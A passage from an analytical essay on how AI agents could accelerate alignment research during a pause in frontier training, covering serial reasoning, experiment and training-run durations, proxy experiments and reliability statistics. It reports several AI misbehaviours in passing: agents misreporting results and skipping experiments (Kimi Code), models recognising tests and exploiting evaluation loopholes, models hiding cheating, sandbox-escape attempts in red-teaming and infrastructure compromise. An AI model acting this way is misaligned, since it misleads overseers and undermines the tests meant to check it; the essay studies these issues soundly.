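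Both methods require someone to describe the next experiment before seeing the result of the last one. Nobody planning Anthropic's training run for Mythos Preview would have listed "the model starts writing notes to a reviewer who doesn't exist" as a possible outcome, so nobody could have prepared the follow-up experiment. If one result in five is a surprise of this sort, the average progress per round is 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² and so on, which never exceeds five steps, even with unlimited teams. Surprises are probably more frequent in conceptual work, because a researcher who finds that a definition fails usually learns that the question was wrong too, and has no list of possible next questions prepared.

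Agents must also be able to manage many experiments at once. *ResearchGym* (2026) let AI agents launch several training runs in parallel and check on them later. One agent started three runs on simulated robot-control tasks, but the logs it kept checking stayed empty. Agents spent their time debugging the coordination and did worse than when they ran experiments one after another. The paper is from February, and newer models may well handle this better.

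AI agents can already save time by looking things up in parallel. In *W&D* (2026), an agent that issued several searches or other tool calls in one turn needed fewer turns, finished sooner and scored better on three tests of research and reasoning. It did best when it searched broadly at first and narrowed down later, but the models could not find a good schedule when left to choose how broadly to search at each stage. This suggests that a project during a hold should use the most agents in its first weeks, when the team knows least about which route is worth following.

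### Faster thinking

Thinking faster shortens a series of reasoning steps that each depend on the last, but adding workers doesn't. AI models produce text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. An adult reads roughly 240 words a minute and speaks about 150.

In August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on chips from Cerebras at up to 750 tokens a second. This is up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* describes a service that runs at up to 2.5 times the standard speed. Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* reports that a smaller coding model has passed 1,000 tokens a second on Cerebras chips.

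| Model and service | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Multiple of human reading speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | about 54 | 2,400 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Fast mode | up to about 134 | 6,000 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 34,000 | 140 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | over 1,000 | 45,000 | 190 |

Output speed is a poor guide to how long a task takes, because a model may write a great deal before it answers. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, Astra at its highest setting took 214 seconds to begin its answer and averaged 19.2 minutes per benchmark task, against a median of 12.6 minutes for comparable models. The firm measured its output at 71 tokens a second in one reading and 54 in another. If Astra generated text at 71 tokens a second throughout the 214 seconds, it wrote about 11,400 words of reasoning before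 its answer, which a person would need about 48 minutes to read.

There is no agreed figure for how fast people think. Much human thought isn't in words, and an expert may reach in one sentence a conclusion that takes a model several pages. The multiples in the table therefore probably overstate how much faster a model thinks. A fairer comparison would time a person and a model on the same research problem and count only answers of equal quality.

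Even so, the possible gain is large enough to change the argument about holds. If a model could do the work in one of Soares's 25-year chains, and each of its words were as useful as a researcher's, it would finish the chain in a little over two months at the Ultrafast rate, well within a six-month hold.

The condition about equal worth matters most. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that AI is rapidly automating technical execution, and that the main bottleneck is turning vague worries into precise, answerable questions and deciding which directions matter. He writes that models can brainstorm ways to make a worry precise but can't yet judge whether a proposal has captured it, and he did not expect that to change within 18 months of March 2026. If he is right, current models are fast at the parts of research that were already easy to divide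 among many workers, and weak at the part that is hard to divide. His claim is a forecast from experience, and no experiment has measured this kind of judgement directly.

Speed also helps with chains that mix thought and short experiments. OpenAI's researchers often run a batch of experiments overnight and review the results in the morning, which allows one round a day. The company expects Ultrafast to allow several rounds in a working day, but it gives no measurements. The gain can only apply to experiments that finish within an hour or two.

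Fast output is scarce for now, since Ultrafast began as a limited preview for selected customers. A lab planning a hold would do best to reserve it for the few chains of steps on the critical path and use ordinary-speed copies for everything else. Faster output would not speed up the people who need to follow the reasoning, who would still read at 240 words a minute.

### Problems with no known shortcut

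Computer scientists define serial work more strictly than Soares does. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) apply this stricter definition to machine learning. They hypothesise that progress on many important problems, including reasoning, decision-making and modelling physical systems, requires more sequential steps, not just more parallel computation.

Sudoku illustrates how dependencies between steps limit parallel work. A solver can fill in many blanks of an easy puzzle independently, but each blank in a hard puzzle depends on the others, so the solver needs a long chain of deductions. Many easy puzzles may take the same total computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones.

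The formal definition of a parallel problem uses a circuit of simple logic gates that solves the problem for N pieces of input. The problem is parallel if the circuit's width (how many gates work side by side) grows no faster than a fixed power of N and its depth (how many gates must act one after another) grows no faster than a fixed power of log N. For a million pieces of input, a depth of (log₂ N)² is about 400. A problem that no such circuit can solve is inherently serial. Most theorists believe that some problems with reasonably fast solutions are inherently serial, but nobody has proved it.

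One example is Rule 110, a row of on-off cells in which eight simple rules set each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Nobody knows a general method for finding a cell's state after N updates that is much better than working through the rows in order. Liu and colleagues hypothesise that the same holds for predicting the motion of many interacting particles, choosing good actions over many steps and answering mathematical questions.

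Results from several groups suggest that, during a hold, many copies of a model making short attempts in parallel can't be relied on to replace one long line of reasoning. On four mathematics benchmarks, writing one long chain of reasoning beat taking a majority vote over several shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. On a benchmark of doctoral-level science questions, adding more votes eventually stopped helping, whereas longer reasoning kept improving accuracy until the model reached the limit of its context window. In a simulated humanoid control task, a neural network twice as deep did better than one 16 times as wide.

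Diffusion models generate an image or a text by removing noise over many steps, one after another. Liu and colleagues also prove that, if such a model is built on a network of fixed depth and its output has a fixed size, it can't solve inherently serial problems however many steps it takes. A faster kind of model will therefore not necessarily get through a chain of reasoning sooner.

The hypothesis concerns the worst case, so a parallel method may still handle most cases in practice, and an approximate answer may be good enough. For problems too hard for any fast method, the total amount of computation matters more than its order. Much research is a search for something easy to recognise once found, such as a counterexample, and such searches are easy to divide among parallel workers. Nobody has shown that any part of alignment research is inherently serial in the formal sense, so the hypothesis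 supports Soares's argument only by analogy.

One practical idea is to replace a question that must be answered in sequential steps with a coarser one. Liu and colleagues point out that computers can quickly tell whether a large number is prime, while finding the factors of one that isn't remains hard. Alignment researchers could likewise ask whether a model is safe enough to run under close monitoring for six months. Answering that may take a much shorter chain of steps than fully explaining the model's goals.

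### Which alignment work forms long chains

Searching for failures in existing models is the most parallel work. Before OpenAI restarted training in October, teams of its agents tried to escape from their restricted environments, and no attempt had to wait for another. The company had to fix the holes before it tested again, so the work that had to be done in sequence was a few rounds of finding and patching, which fitted inside an 11-day pause.

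Testing training methods involves a moderately long chain of steps, each depending on the last. Suppose researchers suspect that a certain group of environments causes a model to cheat. They remove the group, retrain, compare the result and decide what to remove next. Because they can list the possible results in advance (cheating falls, stays the same or rises), it works well to start the follow-up runs for each one early. With three possible results per step, 40 training runs cover four steps at once, so a twelve-step programme takes three rounds. The length of a round depends on how long one run takes and whether there is enough computing power to do all 40 at once.

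Building tools to look inside models takes a series of dependent steps, and its length is hard to predict because each unexpected failure adds more steps. A researcher might train a detector to flag lies from a model's internal activity, then discover that it responds to the topic of conversation instead. They then need a new definition of the target, new data and another detector. Once a detector works, thousands of agents can check it on thousands of cases in a day.

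The work of proving a theorem about oversight is easy to divide among AI agents once someone has written down the right statement to prove. In debate, one proposal for supervising strong models, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. A claim that honest arguments win such debates under stated conditions breaks into smaller claims that different agents can try to prove. This work needs no training runs, so fast models should speed it up a great deal. Choosing conditions that resemble real models still takes judgement, and if the choice is wrong, the work has to start again.

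The longest chains of dependent steps are probably in work on basic concepts. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* (January 2026) classes most theoretical work on understanding intelligence as more serial. One of its examples is ontology identification, the problem of working out how an AI system's internal concepts correspond to the ones people use. Researchers propose a definition, someone finds a case where it fails, and they revise it. Agents can search for these cases quickly and in parallel, but each revision depends on understanding the previous failure, and nobody knows how many revisions the problem needs.

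The same essay points out that AI can also start sooner on problems that are easier to split up. It cites a forecast by the AI Futures group that AI systems able to replace the coding staff of an AGI project will need to handle tasks that would take 130 years of human work. On the naive assumption that alignment researchers are as hard to replace, the forecast gave a date of about 2031. AI systems can take over short, separate tasks much sooner than that. A hold that began now would therefore have plenty of AI labour for hunting failures and testing training methods, but the least help with conceptual work, which has the longest chains of dependent steps.

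## How long experiments and training runs take

Thousands of agents can share the work of testing training methods, and they can start follow-up experiments before earlier ones finish. But they still have to wait for the experiments to run, and designing a week-long training run faster does not shorten it.

### How research agents spend their time

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three coding agents produce computer science papers from start to finish. Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code each wrote three papers on each of 13 topics, 117 in total, using machines with a single graphics processor (GPU). On average, a paper took Claude Code 13.0 hours, Codex 6.8 and Kimi Code 4.1. Experiments took 67–83% of that time and revision 3–8%.

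If nothing could shorten the experiments, Amdahl's law would cap the speedup from infinitely fast agents at 1.5 times when experiments take 67% of the total time and 1.2 times when they take 83%. The true cap is higher because the experiment stage includes time the agent spent writing and debugging code, which Zhang and colleagues don't separate from GPU computing time.

Kimi Code was fast partly because it skipped work. In 77% of its papers, the reported results or methods did not match the files behind them, compared with 31% for Claude Code and 5% for Codex. Claude Code took the longest and had the lowest share of papers with too little experimental evidence (26%, against 82% for Kimi Code). So if agents start spending a smaller share of their time on experiments, someone will have to check that they are still running the experiments.

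Zhang and colleagues also repeated the eight GPU-heavy topics with Codex on H100s, which are much faster chips. The average review score fell from 4.50 to 4.26 out of 10, and they concluded that the bottleneck was weak experimental design, not computing power. But they matched the budget to the earlier runs and compared the quality of the papers, not the hours they took, so the result provides little evidence about whether faster chips shorten research.

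*VibeTraining-Bench* (Peng, Ren et al., 2026) recorded waiting time more directly. It gave six research agents, including ones built on GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, a small base model with 9 billion parameters, a stock of training data and eight A100 GPUs. Each agent had 16 or 24 hours to raise the model's score on one of five tests. On a mathematics test, waiting for training runs and having the results graded took 76–91% of the elapsed time. Across all runs with usable records, the share ranged from 35% to 95%. The 35% comes from an Astra run in which another 36% of the time went unrecorded. These figures understate training time, because when an agent did something else while a model trained, the record counts the other activity.

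They are not a strict minimum either. With enough hardware, a grader can run 150 test problems at the same time. The agents had a fixed number of hours, so a faster agent might have used the time it saved to train more models, which would have raised the share of its hours spent waiting.

A third study, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026), had Claude Opus 4.6 act as a researcher and improve a system in which another language model writes programs for players in two cooperation games. The researcher agent took 25.6 of the 62.2 hours across 12 runs, or 41%. Most of the other 59% was spent waiting for the other model to write its programs. The simulated games took only 15–30 seconds per evaluation.

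| Study and task | Share of time not spent on the agent's own work | Most that a faster agent alone could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, computer science papers | 67–83% (includes some coding) | 1.5 to 1.2 times |
| Peng and colleagues, mathematics | 76–91% | 1.3 to 1.1 times |
| Peng and colleagues, tool use in long dialogues | 69–92% | 1.4 to 1.1 times |
| Peng and colleagues, software repair | 63–88% | 1.6 to 1.1 times |
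| Peng and colleagues, terminal use | 35–95% | 2.9 to 1.1 times |
| Gallego, cooperation games | 59% | 1.7 times |

The cap of 1.7 times on the speedup in Gallego's study holds only if the other language model stays as slow as before. If both models generated text instantly, only the simulations and other overhead would remain, and the cap would rise to between 12 and 57 times. Faster AI can shorten an experiment that consists mostly of running a language model, but not a training run limited by chips.

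All three studies used experiments far smaller than frontier training runs. Waiting probably takes up a larger share of the time in frontier training, because the thought a run needs grows more slowly than its size.

### Short and long alignment experiments

Alignment experiments vary widely in how long they take. In the shortest, a researcher prompts a finished model, reads its answers or its internal activity, and has a result in minutes or hours. OpenAI's tests of whether agents could escape their sandboxes were of this kind. These experiments involve no training, so more copies and faster text generation both help.

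Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a limited set of data, takes longer. On the test of tool use in long dialogues, GPT-5.6 Sol tried seven changes to the 9-billion-parameter model within its 16 hours, an average of at most 2.3 hours each. At that pace, twelve steps that each depended on the one before would take a little over a day. Larger models take longer. The reinforcement learning that Anthropic discarded for Mythos Preview had already taken three days and was only part of that model's training.

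The longest experiments test whether a property survives a full training run. For example, researchers might filter certain material out of a model's pretraining data and check whether the finished model is less likely to deceive its users. They can't find out until the model is trained, which may take months.

| Length of one experiment | Rounds that fit into six months, one after another |
|---|---|
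| One hour | about 4,400 |
| 2.3 hours | about 1,900 |
| One day | 182 |
| One week | 26 |
| Three months | 2 |

Waiting for the shortest experiments to finish hardly limits how much research can be done in a six-month hold. People's ability to understand the results will limit it much sooner. The longest experiments leave time for only one correction to the plan.

### Why frontier training runs take months

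Current training runs can last three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Chan and colleagues consider training runs the most significant slow process in AI development, but say there is no direct evidence of how much such processes hold progress back.

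The length of a run is the total computation it needs divided by the computation its chips do per day, so doubling the number of chips should halve the time. Developers have mostly used extra chips to train bigger models instead, much as Gustafson observed that scientists used faster computers to solve bigger problems. Under a hold, developers could not train bigger models, but they could use new chips to repeat an old training run in less time.

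Adding chips eventually stops helping, because training is a chain of updates. The model processes a batch of examples, the training program adjusts the weights, and the next batch starts from the adjusted weights. More chips allow bigger batches, and bigger batches give more reliable updates, so the run needs fewer of them. In 2018 McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, Amodei among them, fitted a simple formula to this trade-off in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*:

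updates needed = S × (1 + B*/B)

B is the batch size, B* is a critical batch size that depends on the task, and S is the minimum number of updates needed, however large the batch. Doubling the batch nearly halves the number of updates when B is well below B*, but barely reduces it when B is well above B*.

A 90-day run at exactly the critical batch size needs twice the minimum number of updates. With four times the chips and a batch four times as big, it needs 1.25 times the minimum and finishes in about 56 days, but uses 2.5 times as much computation. Even with unlimited chips, the run would take at least 45 days, provided each update takes as long as before. That minimum time is the run's critical path. Developers don't generally publish how close their runs come to it.

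Hardware failures also make very large runs harder. Thousands of chips work in step, so one broken chip can stop all of them until the run restarts from its last checkpoint (a saved copy of the model partway through training). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the training run for Meta's largest model, on about 16,000 GPUs, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. Meta still kept its chips training more than 90% of the time, so failures alone probably don't add many weeks to a well-managed run.

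A hold could also shorten full runs if developers used more efficient training to save time. Chan and colleagues note that more efficient training lets a system reach a given level of ability with less computation, though they can't tell how far that will go. Developers normally use such gains to build stronger models, but during a hold they would be retraining models of the same ability. If efficiency doubled, a three-month run would take six weeks on the same chips. The hold's rules would determine whether developers could use these gains, since more efficient training also makes a stronger model easier to build.

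### Long tasks in reinforcement learning

The chain of updates matters even more in reinforcement learning, where the training data are the model's own attempts at tasks. One attempt from start to finish is an episode. If every update needs fresh episodes from the latest version of the model, then

training time ≥ number of updates × length of an episode

A hundred updates take at least four days with one-hour episodes and at least 100 days with one-day episodes, however many episodes run at once. Running a million episodes in parallel instead of a thousand makes each update more reliable, but the next update can't start any sooner. Updates can take even longer in practice, because the simplest version of the method waits for the slowest episode. If 999 episodes finish in two hours and one takes a day, the update waits a day.

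Asynchronous training removes that idle time. Some chips run episodes continuously, starting them at staggered times, while other chips update the weights whenever enough episodes have finished. There might be an update every 15 minutes, or 96 a day, even though each episode lasts a day.

But an episode that ends now began a day ago, with the model as it was 96 updates earlier, so the training program is learning from the behaviour of an outdated model. It can give more weight to old actions that the current model would also be likely to take, but this correction becomes unreliable as the two versions diverge. Researchers also can't see how an update affects a full day's work until an episode started after that update has finished. Asynchronous training fits more learning into each round, but a hundred rounds that each build on the observed results of the previous one still take 100 days.

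Shortening the episodes helps more. OpenAI's Ultrafast service generates text up to 14 times faster than its standard one. At that top speed, a one-day episode spent entirely on generating text would shrink to 1.7 hours, and the hundred updates would take a week. If the model spent half of that day waiting for programs to run, the episode would still last almost 13 hours and the updates would take 54 days.

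Trainers can also cut a long task into pieces and grade each one, as long as the grader can judge unfinished work. But a model may start looking for ways around its restrictions only after hours of failing at a task, and alignment researchers would never see that behaviour in training on short pieces. The same problem applies to failures that appear only after months of use.

### Chips for parallel experiments

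Running experiments in parallel takes chips as well as agents. The earlier plan, which covers four steps with three possible results each, needs 40 training runs at once. At eight GPUs per run, as in VibeTraining-Bench, that is 320 GPUs, which any frontier company can spare. If each run needed a tenth of the computing power of a frontier run, the same plan would need four frontier-sized clusters.

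AI systems that do research need chips to run, and so do their experiments. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI systems reached expert level and took as much computing power to run as today's systems, one frontier developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. But that would use all the developer's chips and leave none for experiments.

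This is where a hold helps most directly, since it frees the chips that were training the next model. As an illustration, a developer has set aside 100,000 chips for a 90-day run. The same computation would pay for 100 smaller runs of 1% each, in several arrangements:

| Arrangement | Chips per run | Length of each run | Rounds in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 at once | 1,000 | 90 days | 1 |
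| Ten at a time | 10,000 | 9 days | 10 |
| One at a time | 100,000 | about 22 hours | 100 |

All three arrangements use the same amount of compute. Running the experiments one at a time would give a hundred chances to learn from a result and change course, but few small models could use 100,000 chips at once, because their batches would be far above the critical size. The freed chips therefore make it easier to run many experiments at once than to run a long sequence of quick ones. A team testing methods on many environments would gain a great deal, more than a team following one chain of experiments.

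### Whether labour can replace computing power

If extra researchers, human or AI, could get the same knowledge out of fewer experiments, a shortage of chips would matter less. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). A common formula for research output Y, from computing power K and labour L, is

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

The weights of one half are only for simplicity. If σ is above 1, labour can substitute for computing power. With σ = 2 and a fixed number of chips, a thousand times the labour produces 266 times the output. If σ is below 1, adding labour or computing power alone raises output only up to a limit. With σ = 0.5 and the same fixed number of chips, a thousand times the labour produces just under twice the output, and no amount of labour produces more than twice. The formula is then the same as Amdahl's law with half the work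 serial.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from about a decade of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In their baseline version, labour and computing power were substitutes. Their other version assumed that useful experiments must grow along with frontier models. In that version the two were complements, so extra labour achieves little without extra chips. Data from four companies is not enough to decide between the versions.

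Chan and colleagues are uncertain about the same thing. They think that AI improving its own software can't set off an explosive acceleration if experiments need proportionally more computing power as frontier runs grow. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at large scale, but they can already extrapolate from very small scales and may get better at it. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider requiring companies to report the relevant data to governments and outside auditors.

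They also offer a thought experiment, that AI progress would slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers. This is a fair argument that labour matters, but it doesn't settle the dispute. In the formula above, a tenth of the labour leaves 43% of the output when σ = 2 and only 18% when σ = 0.5. A large slowdown is what one would expect if neither labour nor chips can easily replace the other, and then adding researchers would increase output only a little.

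Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic version depends on experiments having to grow with frontier training runs, which would stop growing during a hold. The number of near-frontier experiments a company could run would then stop falling, and would rise as new chips arrived. Labour might still be a poor substitute for chips at a fixed scale.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides some direct, small-scale evidence by measuring how well models choose experiments. In eight AI research tasks, the model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one each time, ran them on a single H100. Each attempt had 40 hours of GPU time and ran one experiment at a time. The benchmark compared the models with the best attempts by 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits.

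Claude Opus 5.5 matched the experts' scores with 2.3 times less GPU time, so a result that took the best human 40 hours took the model about 17. The estimate is very uncertain (the range is 1.15 to 4.37 times), and the tasks are deliberately easy to score. Since December 2025 this multiplier has doubled about every three months. The quality of the final result, regardless of GPU time, has doubled only every 14.6 months, so models' lead over the experts is growing much more slowly than their speed in reaching the experts' level.

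Jaffe and Sherburn stress that the multiplier applies to serial GPU time. With more hours on the clock, a researcher can learn from one result before planning the next experiment, whereas extra chips only widen each batch. So when each experiment depends on earlier results, better judgement could save calendar time that extra chips could not.

More thinking also seems to help. In one variant, Claude Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking while its experiments ran, until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. This variant was 1.38 times as efficient with GPU time as the ordinary version and cost 53% more, but the efficiency gain was within the margin of error. The model spent the extra time predicting results and deciding in advance when to abandon an experiment.

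Cunningham and colleagues (2026), whom Jaffe and Sherburn cite, found that agents approach the cost-effectiveness of expert researchers on optimisation tasks close to frontier work. Their finding concerns whether AI labour can replace human labour, which is a separate question from whether labour can replace chips.

### Ways to shorten experiments

Researchers can save time by starting from a checkpoint instead of training from scratch. A team studying how reinforcement learning changes a model can begin with a pretrained model and skip the months that pretraining took. This applies to a growing part of AI development, since improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Starting from a checkpoint does not help with properties that a model picks up during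 pretraining, such as what it has learned about being tested.

Simple mistakes in loading checkpoints can also spoil training runs. In VibeTraining-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to continue training an earlier model but gave the program the wrong folder, so training started from random weights. This mistake spoiled three of its attempts, and the model trained in one of them solved none of 50 test tasks. When only the path was corrected, the trained model solved 12.

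Running variants together takes fewer rounds of experiments when the variants don't depend on one another, but it causes problems if the agent loses track of what each variant showed. In TasteVal, the model Fable 5.1 put several training runs into one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea partway through, whereas the human experts usually changed one thing at a time.

An agent that can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier runs. The best models had closed about half the gap between the accuracy of guessing that the score would stay the same as last time and the best accuracy that random variation allows. On the present trend, models would close 90% of the gap in about October 2030. For now, predictions are good enough for choosing which experiment to run next, but not for replacing a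 result that matters.

The most important shortcut is the proxy experiment, a small, short run that stands in for a full-scale one. A team can try many ideas on small models at once and give only the best one a full run. Suppose a full run takes 90 days and one idea in three works. A team that tries one idea at a time without proxies needs 270 days on average to find one that works. If the team first spends a day on proxies, each round takes 91 days and the average is 91/v days, where v is the probability that the idea it picks works at full scale.

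| Chance that the proxy's choice works at full scale | Average time to success | Chance of success within a six-month hold |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 114 days | 96% |
| 60% | 152 days | 84% |
| 33% (no better than chance) | 273 days | 56% |

A good proxy saves months, but no proxy reduces the total time below the length of one full run. The saving depends entirely on v, which nobody knows until some full runs have finished.

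### When a proxy misleads

The agents in VibeTraining-Bench always relied on a proxy, because they could see their scores on validation problems but not on the hidden final test. The validation scores were often misleading. On terminal tasks, Astra's chosen system solved 13 of 50 in validation and Kimi K3's solved 12, but on the final test Kimi K3's scored 22.4% and Astra's 13.5%. In mathematics, GPT-5.6 Sol's system scored 59.2% in validation and 50.8% on the final test, well behind the 63.3% of a system trained by GLM-5.2.

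Small samples explain some of this. When Kimi K3 doubled the training examples for software repair, its score rose from 60 to 63 out of 150 tasks. The newer version solved 20 tasks that the older one failed and failed 17 that the older one solved, so the gain of three could easily be chance. In TasteVal, the strongest human researchers used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied between identical runs, and ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. During a hold, an AI workforce could easily fix this by repeating every short experiment several times.

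Repetition doesn't help when the proxy measures the wrong thing. Astra once repaired the code that reads the model's commands, and the number of turns with errors fell from 35 to 23, but the number of tasks solved also fell, from 13 to 9. If Astra had tracked only the error count, it would have kept a change that made the system worse.

Alignment researchers face this problem more than the agents in these benchmarks do, because they have no final test to check their work against. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which the model did not know how its work would be scored and had to build its own measure. The efficiency of both models they tried fell by about half or more, although with only four tasks the drop could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly built its measures from its own training data, and they often predicted the real score poorly.

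Results from small models may also not hold for stronger ones. A training method may stop a small model from cheating because that model can cheat only in crude ways. A stronger model might learn to hide its cheating instead, and the small experiment would not have revealed this. Researchers can look for this problem by running the same experiment on models of several sizes and checking whether the effect shrinks as the models grow. During a hold, they can test nothing stronger than the strongest existing model, so they would still have to extrapolate to the stronger models the hold was meant to prepare for.

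## Failures that show only after long use

A test can mislead even when it runs on the same model that people will use. Testers choose the tasks and run them for hours or days. After release, users set tasks that no tester thought of, leave the model running for weeks, connect it to other systems and sometimes try to make it misbehave.

Tests before release have also become harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues report that models now commonly distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected until after release. They also describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI capabilities rise rapidly but evidence about the risks emerges slowly. Governments risk locking in measures that don't work if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait. A hold would ease this dilemma, because evidence about existing models would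 keep accumulating while frontier capability stayed fixed.

How often a model fails also depends on the setting. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI tested unreleased models with the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding that the tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" in that setting. In this case real use looked safer than the test, but a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would be less safe in real use.

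### Counting clean trials

AI labour is at its best with failures that are merely rare. Take a model that fails a one-hour task with probability p, and assume that the trials are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the chance of failure in another. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

If a tester sees no failures in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p is about 3/n. At that rate, the chance of seeing no failures, e^(−np), is about 5%, the conventional threshold for a surprising result.

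If none of 1,500 patients in a drug trial has a particular side effect, the trial rules out a rate above 1 in 500 with 95% confidence. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. Regulators also want companies to use the rule for side effects that turn up only after a drug goes on sale, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. This can make a side effect look more common than it is. If the trials covered only 1,500 people, a reaction that affects one user in a million could be recorded as affecting up to 1 in 500.

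The number of trials needed grows quickly as the target gets stricter, but a large workforce can run them side by side.

| Upper bound on the failure rate | Clean one-hour trials needed | Time with one copy | Time with 100,000 copies | Time with 10 million copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 342 years | 30 hours | 1 hour |
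| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 3.4 years | 12.5 days |

One failure in n trials raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. If developers repair the fault instead of accepting the higher bound, the system has changed, so strictly they should restart the count from zero. For a bound of one in a million, restarting adds 30 hours of testing, which fits within a hold of any length.

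Even one failure per million hours may be too many. A workforce of 100,000 copies running continuously for a year would work 876 million hours. If each copy failed once per million hours on average, there would be about 876 failures. If each failed once per billion hours, there would still be a 58% chance of at least one. The acceptable rate depends on how much harm one failure can do.

### Testing critical software

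The same arithmetic applied when computers began to fly aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. A system that just meets that limit runs for ten billion hours on average before it fails. A tester with one copy would wait over a million years for the first failure, and a tester with 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. Fault-tolerant computers were so expensive that testers rarely had more than ten.

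An AI developer needs only enough chips to run each copy of a model, and ten million copies would run for a total of ten billion hours in 42 days. A failure that happens once every ten billion hours would appear once in that time on average, which is too little data for a confident estimate of its rate.

Butler and Finelli also examined a shortcut in which programmers fix each bug they find, carry on testing, and use a statistical model to predict the final version's reliability from the failures so far. In one program from an earlier experiment, the model's trend implied that each bug was about a quarter as likely to show up as the one before. On that trend, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years of testing. Programmers find the bugs one after another, but nearly all the testing time is spent on the rarest few,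 and running more copies of the program at once would shorten that time. A million copies would find the last bug in about four months.

Tests can sometimes also run faster than real time. In Butler and Finelli's example, a flight computer that handles ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing. A system that receives one input a day, and that testers can test on each input in a tenth of a second, needs 1.3 years. Most flight software can't benefit from this, but an office agent that spends its day waiting for replies might. The tester must also decide whether each answer was right, which Butler and Finelli point out often takes longer than producing the answer.

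Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by a different route. They asked what somebody with no prior opinion of a system should believe after watching it run for t₀ hours without a failure. The probability that it runs for another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of getting through the next 1,000. For a 99% chance, it would need to have run for 99,000 hours without failure. Any stronger confidence has to come from other evidence, such as knowledge of how engineers designed the system. There is little such evidence for AI models, because nobody writes a model's weights by hand and nobody can yet read them as a programmer reads code.

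Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues more hopefully in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Where they can, he argues, engineers who only follow a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. This is compatible with the 1993 results, which concern failure rates below about one in ten million hours. Testing for higher failure rates is practical, and AI labour makes it much cheaper.

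### Copies that fail together

All of these sums assume independent trials, and copies of one model may not provide them. A developer could reach three million trials by writing 1,000 test tasks and running each of them 3,000 times with small changes. If the model handles one version of a task safely, it will probably handle the next version safely too, so the repeats add little. Survey statisticians correct for this with the formula

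effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of trials in each group of similar ones, and ρ (rho) measures how alike their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ is only 0.1, the three million trials count as about 10,000 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from one in a million to one in 3,300. Running the same tasks more often hardly helps. AI agents could help by writing a far greater variety of tasks, provided they don't all write the same ones.

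Copies may also fail at the same moment. If 100,000 copies each fail independently once in a million hours, one of them fails every ten hours on average, and a 30-hour test has a 95% chance of showing at least one failure. Suppose instead that all failures come from a shared cause, such as a change to a website that all the copies rely on, which occurs once in a million hours and makes all 100,000 fail together. Each copy's average failure rate is the same as before, but the 30-hour test has only a 0.003% chance of catching the event.

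Failures in ordinary software easily coincide. Some engineers hoped to make software very reliable by having separate teams write three versions of a program and taking the majority vote on each output. If each version fails once in a million runs, the program runs every second, and the versions fail independently, the voting system has about one chance in 100 million of failing within an hour. Butler and Finelli calculate that the chance could be as high as 1 in 100 if the failures are not independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested for independence by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than expected from independent failures.

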